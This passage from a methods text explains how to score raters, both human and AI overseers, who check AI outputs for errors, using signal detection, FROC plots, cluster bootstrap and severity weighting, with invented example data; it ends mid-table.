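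If raters can mark as much as they like and any overlap counts as a match, a rater who highlights the whole answer gets credit for catching every error in it. Researchers can prevent this by limiting each mark to one claim and asking raters to explain briefly what is wrong. A mark then counts as a hit if it covers the wrong words listed in the error record and the explanation fits that error. For example, marking "1948" is a hit if the rater's explanation is "the book came out in 1949", but not if it is "Orwell did not write this book".

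A mark sometimes deserves credit even if it is not on the sentence that contains the error. One text in *MEDEC* (2024), a collection of clinical texts with planted errors, describes a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and states that no heart murmur is audible. The planted error was the diagnosis, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, flagged the missing murmur because aortic stenosis usually causes one. It correctly identified that the diagnosis did not fit the findings, but flagged the wrong sentence. The error record should list every passage that a rater could reasonably mark for each error, so that annotators do not have to decide such cases after seeing the marks.

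Two marks on the same error should count as one hit. When the error is a missing item, the match has to be based on the rater's written comment. Whoever does the matching should not know which rater or experimental group a mark came from.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Scoring whole outputs can give a rater credit for a mistake. Chakraborty (2013), in *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis*, describes a radiologist who overlooks a cancer but reports a harmless spot elsewhere in the same image. Ordinary ROC scoring counts these two errors as a hit, because the image contains a cancer and the radiologist called it abnormal. Experts are less likely than beginners to get credit this way, so ignoring location makes the two groups look more alike, and a study needs more readers or images to tell them apart.

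A right-reason hit occurs when a rater rejects an incorrect output and points to a real error in it. In the invented data set, raters rejected 120 of the 240 outputs with errors. Suppose they marked a real error in 110 of these and only sound claims in the other 10. Counting only right-reason hits lowers H from 0.50 to 0.458. F is still 0.10, so d′ falls from 1.28 to 1.18 and c rises from +0.64 to +0.69.

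With this version of d′, a rater who guesses no longer scores zero on average. Suppose a rater rejects one output in ten at random and marks one of the ten claims in each rejected output at random. In outputs with one wrong claim, the mark lands on the error in a tenth of the rejections, so the right-reason H is 0.01 while F is 0.10. The ordinary d′ is 0, but the right-reason d′ is −1.04. It is therefore better to report right-reason hits alongside the ordinary H than in place of it, and to compare a right-reason d′ only with others calculated the same way.

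The choice can change which of two people seems better. Two doctors checked 569 of the texts in *MEDEC*, each containing one error or none. They decided whether there was an error and, if so, which sentence it was in. The table gives their results for the two most common kinds of error.

| Texts containing | Doctor 1 reported an error | Doctor 1 named the right sentence | Doctor 2 reported an error | Doctor 2 named the right sentence |
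|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| A mistake in managing the patient | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |

Doctor 1 seems clearly better at catching errors when location is ignored. When the doctors must also identify the right sentence, that lead almost disappears for diagnoses and reverses for patient management. Across all the texts, including the correct ones, Doctor 1 was 80 per cent accurate on whether a text contained an error, compared with 72 per cent for the other doctor, but 66 per cent compared with 67 when the sentence also had to be right. Two doctors are too few to show how common such changes are, and some of the "wrong" sentences may have been reasonable choices, as in the case of the missing murmur.

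AI overseers have given the right reason almost every time when the errors were easy to verify. Chen and colleagues, who define right-reason hits similarly, collected 4,551 usable judgements from five AI overseers on 19 tasks. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one of the user's requirements, such as a restaurant that was too expensive for someone on a budget. The overseers named the broken requirement in 98.1 per cent of their hits, whereas guessing would identify it only about a third of the time in a task with three requirements. The share stayed between 97.5 and 98.4 per cent regardless of how detailed an explanation came with the recommendation.

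So these overseers were not catching errors just by rejecting everything, although some of them rejected many correct recommendations. But the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen, so the result may not apply to errors that a checker has to know about or search for. There were also no human overseers.

When H is close to 1, a small share of hits made for the wrong reason can noticeably lower d′, because z changes quickly there. When recommendations came without an explanation, Chen and colleagues' overseers had an H of 0.993, and 98.4 per cent of the hits were for the right reason. Multiplying the two gives a right-reason H of about 0.977, which lowers d′ by almost half a unit. In the invented data, a larger fall in H, from 0.50 to 0.458, lowers d′ by only 0.10.

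Counting right-reason hits also requires a complete record of the errors in each output. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted a false fact in the source passages given to a model, for example by changing a 48 per cent rise in basketball attendance to 35 per cent. AI judges then checked the model's answers against the original passages for any factual error, but the labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted one. Human reviewers examined 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms and found that none was clearly false. In each case, the judge had found another error, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear. In a study of right-reason hits, a rater who rejected an output because of an unrecorded error would likewise seem to have been right by luck.

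### Why longer outputs change the results

Marks on claims can be linked to decisions about whole outputs with a simple model. Suppose a rater marks each wrong claim with probability h and each right claim with probability f, makes each mark independently of the others, and rejects an output if it has any marks at all. An output escapes rejection only if every claim in it escapes a mark. For an output with n claims, w of them wrong,

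probability of rejection = 1 − (1 − h)ʷ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʷ

With h = 0.35 and f = 0.02, the rates from the invented marks, the rater rejects a clean output of ten claims with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18. If one of the ten claims is wrong, the probability is 1 − 0.65 × 0.98⁹ = 0.46. The next table compares clean outputs with outputs that contain exactly one wrong claim, at four lengths.

| Claims in each output | F | H | d′ | c |
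|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.67 | +1.22 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.24 | −1.23 |

The rater judges individual claims equally well in every row, but a longer output has more chances for a false mark, and one false mark is enough for a rejection. Going from ten claims to thirty cuts d′ from 0.80 to 0.47 and turns an apparent lean towards approval into a slight lean towards rejection. Someone who saw only the decisions about whole outputs might conclude that long answers confuse raters and make them suspicious.

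The rise in H is also misleading. The rater marks the one real error 35 per cent of the time at every length, so the right-reason H is always 0.35. In outputs with ten claims, about three-quarters of the hits are for the right reason, but in outputs with a hundred claims, fewer than two-fifths are.

These results depend on the longer outputs having no more errors than the shorter ones. If a thirty-claim output has three wrong claims, the same proportion as one in ten, H rises to 0.84, F is still 0.45, and d′ is 1.11, higher than the 0.80 for ten claims. Length can raise or lower response-level sensitivity, depending on how much the number of errors grows with length. If two models write answers of different lengths, a difference in d′ may have nothing to do with how convincing their errors are.

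Real marks are unlikely to be independent. Comparing the model's predicted rejection rates with the actual rates can show how far a study departs from independence, and the invented data set departs from it considerably.

| Severity level | Predicted rejection rate | Actual rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18% | 10% |
| Minor | 46% | 30% |
| Major | 64% | 60% |
| Critical | 76% | 90% |

At a rate of 2 per cent, raters would falsely mark 32 of the 1,600 claims in clean outputs. If these marks were independent, they would fall in about 29 of the 160 outputs, but raters rejected only 16. The false marks may have been clustered, with two in each rejected output, perhaps because suspecting one claim made raters doubt those near it. Or raters may have marked claims in more than 16 outputs and approved some of those outputs anyway.

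The minor and critical rows suggest that a single value of h is too simple. Raters may notice critical errors more often than minor ones, and may mark a minor error but still approve the output. Knowledge of the subject also matters. A rater who knows Orwell's life well may catch every error in an answer about him, while one who doesn't may catch none.

Raters may also stop reading after they find one error, since that is enough reason to reject the output. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for a related tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding one. Stopping early lowers the claim-level hit rate because later errors go unmarked, but it does not change the decision about the output. Researchers who want claim-level rates should ask raters to read to the end.

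Raters' attention may also fade in a long text. If they skim, both h and f will probably fall, and the model will predict more rejections than occur. Calculating the mark rates separately for short and long outputs, and for the beginning and end of each output, would show whether this happens.

### Plots from radiology

Claim-level F requires a count of right claims, but a scan has no equivalent count of harmless places that a radiologist might have marked. Psychologists had already faced this problem in a 1961 experiment by Egan and colleagues, in which people listened for an unknown number of faint tones and pressed a button whenever they thought they heard one. A false press could come at any moment, so nobody could count the opportunities for false alarms.

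The free-response ROC (FROC) plot avoids the problem by counting false marks per image. The vertical axis gives the share of all abnormalities that the reader marked in the right place. The horizontal axis gives the average number of false marks per image, which has no upper limit. Readers rate their confidence in each mark. The first point on the curve includes only the most confident marks, and each later point adds the marks from the next confidence level down. The invented marks have no ratings, so they give a single point, with 35 per cent of errors found and 72/400 = 0.18 false marks per output.

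Researchers should not use the area under this curve as a score. A perfect reader, who marks every abnormality and nothing else, has a curve that goes straight up the vertical axis, so the area is zero. Extra false marks extend the curve to the right and can increase the area. In a data set with 20 combinations of reader and imaging method, *Empirical plots from FROC data* found almost no relationship between this area and the area under an ordinary ROC curve. The area under an ROC curve is a standard measure of how well readers separate diseased patients from healthy ones.

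The alternative FROC plot, or AFROC, changes the horizontal axis to the share of clean images (those without abnormalities) that have at least one false mark. Multiple false marks on an image count once, at the highest confidence rating among them, so the axis runs from 0 to 1. The area under the AFROC curve is the probability that an abnormality gets a higher rating than any mark on a clean image. A reader who marks nothing scores 0.5 for leaving clean images alone, while one who marks every clean image but never finds an abnormality scores 0. In the same data set, this area was closely related to the ordinary ROC area.

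If the only clean outputs the invented raters marked were the 16 they rejected, their AFROC point is at 0.10 on the horizontal axis and 0.35 on the vertical axis. An output with three errors affects the vertical value three times as much as an output with one, though a weighted version of the plot can give each output equal influence.

Both plots can be used for text if raters mark errors freely and rate their confidence in each mark. The count of false marks per output is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how finely annotators split the correct claims. Adding 3,600 obvious truths halved the claim-level F, but this count would have stayed at 0.18. Output length still affects both horizontal axes, since a longer output gives raters more chances to make a false mark. When lengths differ, it would help to also report false marks per thousand words.

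An AFROC plot also needs enough clean outputs, which may be scarce if most long answers contain some error. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the bowel in low-dose CT scans, had very few normal cases in one analysis, so it counted false marks on all the scans. Researchers studying text can do the same, but they then need a complete record of the errors in the flawed outputs too.

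Putting the AFROC rates into the formulas for d′ and c is risky. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI systems that searched documents for planted defects, calculated both measures from hits per defect and false alarms per clean document. Doing the same with the invented data gives H = 0.35 and F = 0.10, so d′ = 0.90 and c = +0.83. But H is the chance of marking one claim, while F is the chance of marking anything in an output of ten claims. The formula for d′ assumes that the rater applies the same test to signals and non-signals, and here the rater has ten chances to respond to each non-signal. The figures can still be useful for comparing systems that check the same documents, but a d′ of 0 would not mean that a system was guessing.

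### Resampling whole outputs

Ten claims from one output provide less information than ten claims from ten outputs. Claims from the same output share a subject and a writing style, and often a single rater reads them all in one sitting. A rater who knows nothing about the subject may miss every error, and one who distrusts the output may mark several correct claims as errors. One error can also cause another, as when a wrong publication date leads to a wrong interval.

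A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If each output has m claims and the correlation between responses to claims in the same output is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of claims divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand claims from ten-claim outputs are equivalent to about 526 independent claims, because 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A thousand claims from hundred-claim outputs are equivalent to about 92. Splitting the same outputs into more claims adds very little information.

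Researchers can allow for this with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole outputs:

1. Draw 400 outputs at random from the 400 in the study, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims and marks from each drawn output together.
3. Calculate H, F, d′ and c from the new sample.
4. Repeat the process several thousand times.
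5. Take the middle 95 per cent of the results for each measure as its confidence interval.

If the study fixed the numbers of clean and flawed outputs in advance, researchers should resample the two groups separately. If several raters judged the same output, all their responses to it should stay together. Raters also differ, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about raters in general should resample the raters too, keeping all of each rater's decisions together.

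Related judgements should be resampled together, grouped by what they have in common. Selvam and Ghosh obtained up to nine verdicts from each planted false fact, because three models wrote answers based on it and three judged each answer. They resampled whole sets of verdicts 10,000 times to test whether judges were more lenient towards answers from their own model. Judges caught 0.5 percentage points fewer of the planted errors in such answers, with an interval from 2.7 points fewer to 1.7 more, so there was no clear sign of leniency. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used a related statistical method and grouped its results by planted error, giving 145 groups. Grouping by error suits a study that tests many reviewers on the same errors.

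Law and colleagues took a simpler approach, averaging each participant's ratings of the four wrong statements, and separately of the six right ones, before comparing the groups. Each person then contributed one figure per measure instead of several related ones. Averaging accounts for differences between people but not between statements, so with only four wrong statements, the results could depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

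Thousands of judgements can still leave a wide interval if they come from only a few tasks. Chen and colleagues found that overseers' odds of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation fell to about a third when each customer review named the restaurant it described. When the researchers resampled the 19 tasks, the interval ran from 0.16 to 0.62 times the original odds, even though the study had more than 4,500 judgements. They also repeated the analysis leaving out each task in turn, and found that no single task was responsible for the result.

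## Weighting errors by severity

A threshold treats all outputs on the same side of it alike. Under the any-error rule, overlooking a wrong publication date and overlooking a dangerous drug dose each count as one miss. Researchers who think the second miss is worse can weight each severity level in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both could produce a "severity-weighted d′".

Weighting hits by severity gives raters more credit for catching serious errors, but only rejections of error-free outputs count as false alarms. Fuzzy signal detection treats a slightly wrong output as partly incorrect and partly correct, so rejecting it is partly a hit and partly a false alarm. The two methods can give very different results from the same weights and decisions.

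### Weighted hits

The weighted hit rate is the total weight of the flawed outputs that raters reject, divided by the total weight of all the flawed outputs. With weights of 0.2 for minor, 0.6 for major and 1 for critical, the invented data set gives these totals:

| Severity level | Weight | Outputs | Total weight | Rejected | Weight rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.2 | 120 | 24 | 36 | 7.2 |
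| Major | 0.6 | 80 | 48 | 48 | 28.8 |
| Critical | 1 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| All | | 240 | 112 | 120 | 72 |

H is therefore 72/112, or 0.643. F is still 16/160, or 0.10, so d′ = 1.65 and c = +0.46. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so weights of 1, 3 and 5 would give the same result.

Steeper weights raise H because these raters catch serious errors more often than minor ones. F is 0.10 in every row of the next table.

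| Weights for minor, major and critical | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (the any-error rule) | 0.50 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.643 | 1.65 | +0.46 |
| 1, 5, 25 | 0.774 | 2.03 | +0.27 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

A researcher could report almost any d′ between 1.28 and 2.56 for the same 400 decisions by choosing different weights, even if the weights always rise with severity. The reported bias would range from a clear lean towards approval to none.

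A weighted H equals the ordinary H from a study with a different mix of outputs. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the raters get the same H as they would under the any-error rule in a study with 24 minor outputs, 48 major ones and 40 critical ones, if they rejected the same share of each. Two studies with identical weights can therefore get different results if one has more critical outputs. To avoid this, researchers can fix how much each level counts towards H. If minor outputs count for 20 per cent, major ones for 30 per cent and critical ones for 50 per cent, these raters have an H of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69, however many outputs of each kind the study contains.

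Steep weights also make the result less precise. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the 40 critical outputs supply two-thirds of the total weight. Changing one judgement about a critical output moves H by 1.6 percentage points, while changing one about a minor output moves it by less than 0.1. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The study has 240 flawed outputs, but the effective sample size is about 85 with these weights and about 170 with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

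### Weights within an output

In radiology, a weighted version of the AFROC plot stops patients with many abnormalities from having more influence than patients with one. Chakraborty's *Empirical plots* describes how serious this imbalance was with bone scans, where a patient may have from a few abnormalities to a hundred.

The weighted AFROC gives each abnormality a weight, and the weights within each patient's case sum to 1. *Meanings of FROC figures of merit* illustrates this with four diseased patients, two with one abnormality each and two with two. In the ordinary plot, each of the six abnormalities raises the curve by 1/6, so a patient with two raises it by 1/3. In the weighted plot, each patient raises it by 1/4. If the weights of a patient's two abnormalities are 0.6 and 0.4, finding the first raises the curve by 0.15 and finding the second by 0.10. Weighting raises the area under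 the curve from 0.771 to 0.788 in this example.

These weights can reflect clinical importance. *Empirical plots* suggests basing them on the death rate for each type of abnormality. But the weights compare an abnormality only with others in the same patient. If every patient has exactly one abnormality, each has a weight of 1, so the weighted and ordinary plots are identical and a patient with a fatal cancer counts no more than a patient with a trivial one.

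The same method works for marks on text. Suppose annotators count the wrong date in the seven-claim Orwell answer and the wrong interval that follows from it as one mistake. The answer then has two minor errors (the school and the date) and one major one (the missing *Animal Farm*). With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 1, a rater who notices only the omission scores 60 per cent on this answer, and one who marks only the two minor errors scores 40 per cent. An answer whose only fault is a misspelt name would still count as much as this one, because its single error would have a weight of 1. To make outputs with serious errors count more, researchers can multiply each output's score by a second weight based on its severity level, then divide the total by the sum of those second weights.

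### Fuzzy signal detection

Parasuraman and colleagues developed fuzzy signal detection for cases where the signal has no sharp boundary. They borrowed from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a category to any degree from 0 to 1. In their air traffic example, two aircraft on course to collide have a signal degree of 1. The degree falls to 0.90 at the legal separation limit of 5 nautical miles, 0.50 at 10 miles and close to 0 at 20.

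For a study of raters, let s be the degree to which an output is incorrect and r the degree to which the rater rejects it. Each output then belongs partly to each of the four outcomes:

hit = min(s, r)

miss = max(s − r, 0)

false alarm = max(r − s, 0)

correct approval = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

Suppose a major error gives an output an s of 0.6, and a rater rejects it to degree 0.8. The hit is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.6. The miss is 0 because the rater did not react too weakly. The false alarm is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 because the rater overreacted. The correct approval is the smaller of 1 − 0.6 and 1 − 0.8, which is 0.2. The four values always sum to 1. If the rater had chosen 0.6, the output would have counted as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a correct approval, with no miss or false alarm.

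The hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of 1 − s. Researchers then use the usual formulas to compute d′ and c from these rates. When s and r can only be 0 or 1, the calculation is the same as in ordinary signal detection.

With approve-or-reject decisions, r is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval, which makes the formulas simpler. A rejection is a hit to degree s and a false alarm to degree 1 − s. In the invented data, with s equal to 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the totals are:

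| Severity level | s | Rejected | Hits | False alarms | Sum of s | Sum of 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 160 |
| Minor | 0.2 | 36 | 7.2 | 28.8 | 24 | 96 |
| Major | 0.6 | 48 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 48 | 32 |
| Critical | 1 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| All | | 136 | 72 | 64 | 112 | 288 |

H = 72/112 = 0.643 and F = 64/288 = 0.222, so d′ = 1.13 and c = +0.20. H is the same as with weighted hits, so the drop in d′ from 1.65 to 1.13 comes entirely from a higher F. F is higher because three-quarters of the false alarms are now on outputs that contain an error.

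Counting those false alarms makes sense only if raters were supposed to tolerate small errors. A rater who perfectly follows an instruction to reject any output with a false statement would reject all 240 flawed outputs, and fuzzy scoring would still give that rater an F of 128/288, or 0.44. Weighted hits would give the same rater an F of 0. Fuzzy scoring therefore suits instructions such as "Rate how seriously wrong this output is" much better than "Reject the output if anything in it is false".

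The absolute size of the weights matters here as well as their ratios. An s of 0.6 means the output is more incorrect than correct. Scaling the weights of 1, 5 and 25 so that the largest is 1 gives 0.04, 0.2 and 1, so an output with a major error counts as four-fifths correct. H is then 0.774, as with weighted hits, but F is 0.262, d′ is 1.39 and c is −0.06. With this scoring, the same raters lean very slightly towards rejection, whereas under weighted hits they leaned towards approval.

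### Three perfect raters with different scores

Three raters who can always tell the four severity levels apart may still differ in strictness. One might reject every flawed output, another only those with major or critical errors, and the third only those with critical errors. A good measure of sensitivity should give them the same score because they are equally able to tell the levels apart.

| Rater rejects | H | F | d′ | Misses plus false alarms |
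|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flawed output | 1.00 | 0.444 | unbounded | 128 |
| Major and critical | 0.786 | 0.111 | 2.01 | 56 |
| Critical only | 0.357 | 0 | unbounded | 72 |

The rater who rejects major and critical outputs makes the fewest fuzzy mistakes. No approve-or-reject rule can do better, because rejecting an output adds 1 − s to the total and approving it adds s, so it is best to reject whenever s is above 0.5. Yet this rater has by far the lowest d′, at 2.01. The other two have 2.76 and 2.56 even after the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1 lowers their scores. With an ordinary threshold at any severity level, all three raters would have an H of 1 or an F of 0, and therefore an unbounded d′.

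A rater who must say yes or no can't give the right answer to an output with an s of 0.6. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that fuzzy analysis can therefore understate accuracy when the task allows only two responses, and that the penalty grows as s approaches 0.5. They also advise against comparing such results with those from a task that allows graded responses. Even two raters' scores on the same yes-or-no task may not be comparable if one rater gets more outputs with middling errors.

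They suggest several remedies:

- Collect a graded response, such as a rating of confidence or probability, even if the rater must also make a yes-or-no decision.
- Round s to 0 or 1 at whatever cut-off suits the purpose, and use ordinary signal detection.
- Leave out the outputs with middling values of s.
- Repeat the ordinary analysis with several cut-offs.

All of these except the graded response are versions of the threshold rules. A study that has already collected approve-or-reject decisions has no graded responses, so following the inventors' own advice means using a threshold rule.

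### Graded responses

Szalma and Hancock (2013), in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, tested fuzzy scoring with both kinds of response. They showed people a grey square for one of seven durations and asked how long it had lasted. The shortest duration had an s of 0, the longest an s of 1, and the other five were evenly spaced between them. In the first experiment, six students rated each duration from 1 to 7. The durations differed by 20 milliseconds in a hard version of the task and by 80 in an easier one. Payments encouraged the students to be lenient, neutral or strict in different sessions.

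Szalma and Hancock scored the ratings with the fuzzy formulas and also in the ordinary way, for which they divided both the durations and the responses into two groups. Fuzzy scoring gave significantly higher sensitivity wherever they could compare the two methods. In the hard version, fuzzy sensitivity ranged from 1.11 to 1.30 and averaged 1.19. Ordinary scoring, with the middle duration counted as a non-signal, gave an average of 0.56 for the four students whose results fitted the theory's bell curves.

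In the second experiment, four other people did similar tasks, one of which allowed only yes-or-no answers. The table gives the results for the 20-millisecond task in cases where the curves fitted well enough to compare. Ordinary scoring has two figures because the middle duration could count as either a signal or a non-signal.

| Participant | Response | Ordinary d′ | Fuzzy d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
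| 1 | Seven-point | 1.24 or 1.45 | 1.66 |
| 3 | Seven-point | 0.63 or 0.65 | 1.26 |
| 1 | Yes or no | 1.69 or 1.68 | 1.16 |
| 2 | Yes or no | 1.07 or 1.10 | 0.82 |

Fuzzy scoring raised sensitivity with seven-point responses and lowered it with yes-or-no responses, as Parasuraman and colleagues had warned it might. Szalma and Hancock explain that the increase came from keeping information that ordinary scoring discards when it reduces seven levels to two. They also note that the ordinary results sometimes depended on how they classified the middle duration, a choice that fuzzy scoring avoids. They do not argue that fuzzy scoring is always better, and they stress that it depends on a valid way of assigning s.

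But a higher d′ is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose someone in the first experiment had ignored the screen and pressed 4 every time, so that r was always 0.5. Because the seven durations were equally common, the formulas give an H of 2.5/3.5 = 0.714 and an F of 1/3.5 = 0.286, so d′ is 1.13. Someone who couldn't tell the durations apart would therefore score nearly as well as the average student in the hard version. The comparison is rough because Szalma and Hancock estimated each student's sensitivity from a curve fitted to three sets of payments. The students must have had some real ability, since their ordinary d′ was above 0. Still, much of the apparent gain from fuzzy scoring could come from the partial credit the formulas give any moderate answer.

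The same thing can happen in a study of AI outputs. If raters could answer "clean", "minor", "major" or "critical", with values of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, someone who answered "minor" to all 400 invented outputs would have H = 0.43, F = 0.11 and d′ = 1.04. Yes-or-no decisions avoid this fault, because a rater who rejects outputs at random has equal H and F and so a d′ of 0, but fuzzy d′ can then give perfect raters low scores. With graded responses, it gives perfect raters full marks but can also give useless raters high scores.

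To estimate how much of a score from graded responses reflects ability, researchers can randomly shuffle each rater's responses among the outputs that the rater saw, recalculate d′, and repeat this many times. If d′ averages 1.0 for the shuffled responses and is 1.2 for the real ones, the rater has shown only a little ability to tell the outputs apart.

The responses must also measure the same thing as s. A rater who is certain that an output contains one trivial error should answer 1 on a confidence scale but 0.2 on a severity scale. If researchers use the confidence rating as r, this correct answer counts as a false alarm of 0.8. Parasuraman and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to put r and s on the same scale, though they accept that the available data may not allow it. For AI outputs, asking "How serious is the worst error?" fits s better than asking "How sure are you that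 there is an error?"

Some raters avoid the ends of a scale. In an example from Parasuraman and colleagues, s runs from 0 to 1 but the responses, r, run only from 0.3 to 0.7. The observer puts the signals in perfect order, and the correlation between s and r is above 0.99, yet the fuzzy formulas give a d′ of only about 1.85. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest correlation as an alternative measure in such cases. Correlation also averages 0 for a rater who guesses, but it does not show whether a rater reacts too strongly or too weakly to everything.

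### Where the weights come from

The most direct basis for weights is expected harm, which is the chance that a reader will rely on an error multiplied by the damage if they do. Suppose half of readers rely on a wrong date, which costs them £2 each in wasted time, and a tenth rely on a wrong drug dose, which costs £5,000 each in medical care. The expected harms are £1 and £500 per reader. With these weights, the results would depend almost entirely on the dose errors, so the study would need many of them.

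Harm-based weights can also show which of the errors that raters approve would do the most harm. If the weights of 1, 5 and 25 measured harm, the 32 major errors that the invented raters approved would do 160 units of harm, more than the 100 from the 4 critical errors or the 84 from the minor ones. Adding the harm from rejecting 16 clean outputs would give a total for the whole checking process, which may be more useful to a manager than d′. But the same error can do very different amounts of harm in different uses, and researchers rarely have good figures for the probabilities or the amounts of harm.

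Translation researchers use conventional weights instead. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for recording errors in translations, commonly assigns 1 penalty point to a minor error, 5 to a major one and 25 to a critical one. Using a familiar scale makes it harder to choose weights that favour a particular result. But a scale designed for translations may not suit factual answers or code, where a critical error could be far more than 25 times as harmful as a minor one.

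MQM also adds the penalties for all the errors in a text, whereas a severity level depends only on the worst one. The seven-claim Orwell answer has three minor errors and one major one, so its total is 8 points, or 7 if the date and the interval count as one mistake. Counting only the worst error would give 5. Adding penalties makes sense when each error does separate harm. But in fuzzy scoring s cannot exceed 1, so researchers would have to decide how many points make an output completely incorrect.

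Other researchers weight information by its importance to the question. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) measure a fact's importance by asking several strong language models the same question and counting how many mention the fact. The resulting scores correlated with human judgements at 0.70.

Popularity is an imperfect guide to importance, since every model might omit a rare but fatal side effect. The method also has no rule for how much more weight a more popular fact should get. A false claim will probably not appear in the reference answers, so anyone adapting the method to score raters would have to give it the weight of the fact it contradicts or replaces.

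*Beyond Precision* has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for its salience, or how central it is to the topic. It converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a number researchers can choose, and adds the two results to get the fact's weight. With both multipliers set to 1, a fact rated 5 for relevance and 3 for salience has a weight of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A fact with the lowest rating on both has a weight of 0, so missing an error in it would not lower a rater's score.

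Severity weights can also come from a vote. Wanner and colleagues, whose own measures use a language model's labels, describe earlier research that based the importance of a piece of information on how many assessors considered it vital. For error severity, if four of five experts say an error would make them refuse the output, its weight could be 0.8. This uses the experts' disagreement instead of hiding it. But a vote measures how many people think an error is serious, not how serious they think it is, so an error that all five consider barely disqualifying would get the same weight as one they all consider catastrophic.

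Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, base their weights on school grading. A language model divides a reference answer into points and labels each one critical (weight 3), moderate (2) or minor (1). An answer gets full, half or no credit for each point. Yu and colleagues tested how well the scores matched GPT-4o's rankings of the answers, then repeated the test with equal and random weights. The table gives the correlations for three of their data sets.

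| Data set | Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.526 |
| Meeting summaries | 0.582 | 0.592 | 0.546 |
| Questions on several documents | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.328 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that it is necessary to distinguish important points from minor ones. But weighting made little difference in their results, and equal weights did slightly better on the meeting summaries. This may be partly because weights between 1 and 3 seldom change which of two answers scores higher. Weights can still change d′ when the ranking stays the same, because d′ depends on the size of H. In the invented data, replacing equal weights with 1, 2 and 3 raises d′ by a fifth.

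These studies take their weights from four different sources, and none of their tests compares the weights with the harm that errors cause. A researcher could cite a precedent for any of these schemes, even though they are quite different.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Many different weights are defensible, so a researcher who has seen the ratings can usually find some that support the conclusion they prefer. Suppose a second group of raters judges the invented outputs. Like the original group, they reject 10 per cent of the clean outputs. The original group rejected 30 per cent of the outputs with minor errors, 60 per cent of those with major errors and 90 per cent of those with critical errors, while the second group rejects 50, 60 and 70 per cent.

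| Weights for minor, major and critical | Original group's d′ | Second group's d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| 1, 5, 25 | 2.03 | 1.69 |

The second group is better with equal weights, the groups tie with the school-grading weights, and the original group is much better with the MQM weights. Someone who wanted to show that the second group's training had worked could report the equal-weights result and argue that severity is subjective, while someone who wanted the opposite result could report the MQM one and point out that MQM is widely used.

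Researchers can prevent this by writing down the weights, the reasons for them and the scoring method before anyone sees the ratings. They should say whether they will count false alarms only on clean outputs, whether an output's weight depends on its worst error or all its errors, and whether they will adjust the weights for the number of outputs at each severity level. If they need a pilot study to choose the weights, they should leave its ratings out of the main results.

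The written definitions of the severity levels need to be final by then too, because moving an error to another level changes its weight. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, relabelling one major error as critical has the same effect as adding 20 minor errors, so disagreements between annotators about severity matter more as the gaps between the weights grow.

It also helps to choose one or two alternative sets of weights in advance, such as equal weights and a steeper set, and to report the results for all of them. If the same group ranks first under every set, readers can accept the conclusion without agreeing on the weights. If the order changes, as it does here, the separate rejection rates for minor, major and critical outputs show why, and anyone can reweight them.

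## Comparing models and choosing what to report

Researchers often compare two models to find out whose errors raters catch more easily, and the result can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose the invented data set came from Model A and the same raters also judge 400 outputs from Model B. The two models have the same mix of outputs and the same rejection rates, except that raters reject 30 per cent of Model A's outputs with minor errors and only 10 per cent of Model B's.

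| Severity level | Outputs from each model | Model A: rejected | Model B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 160 | 16 (10%) | 16 (10%) |
| Minor | 120 | 36 (30%) | 12 (10%) |
| Major | 80 | 48 (60%) | 48 (60%) |
| Critical | 40 | 36 (90%) | 36 (90%) |

The threshold rules give these results:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | d′ 1.28, c +0.64 | d′ 1.03, c +0.77 |
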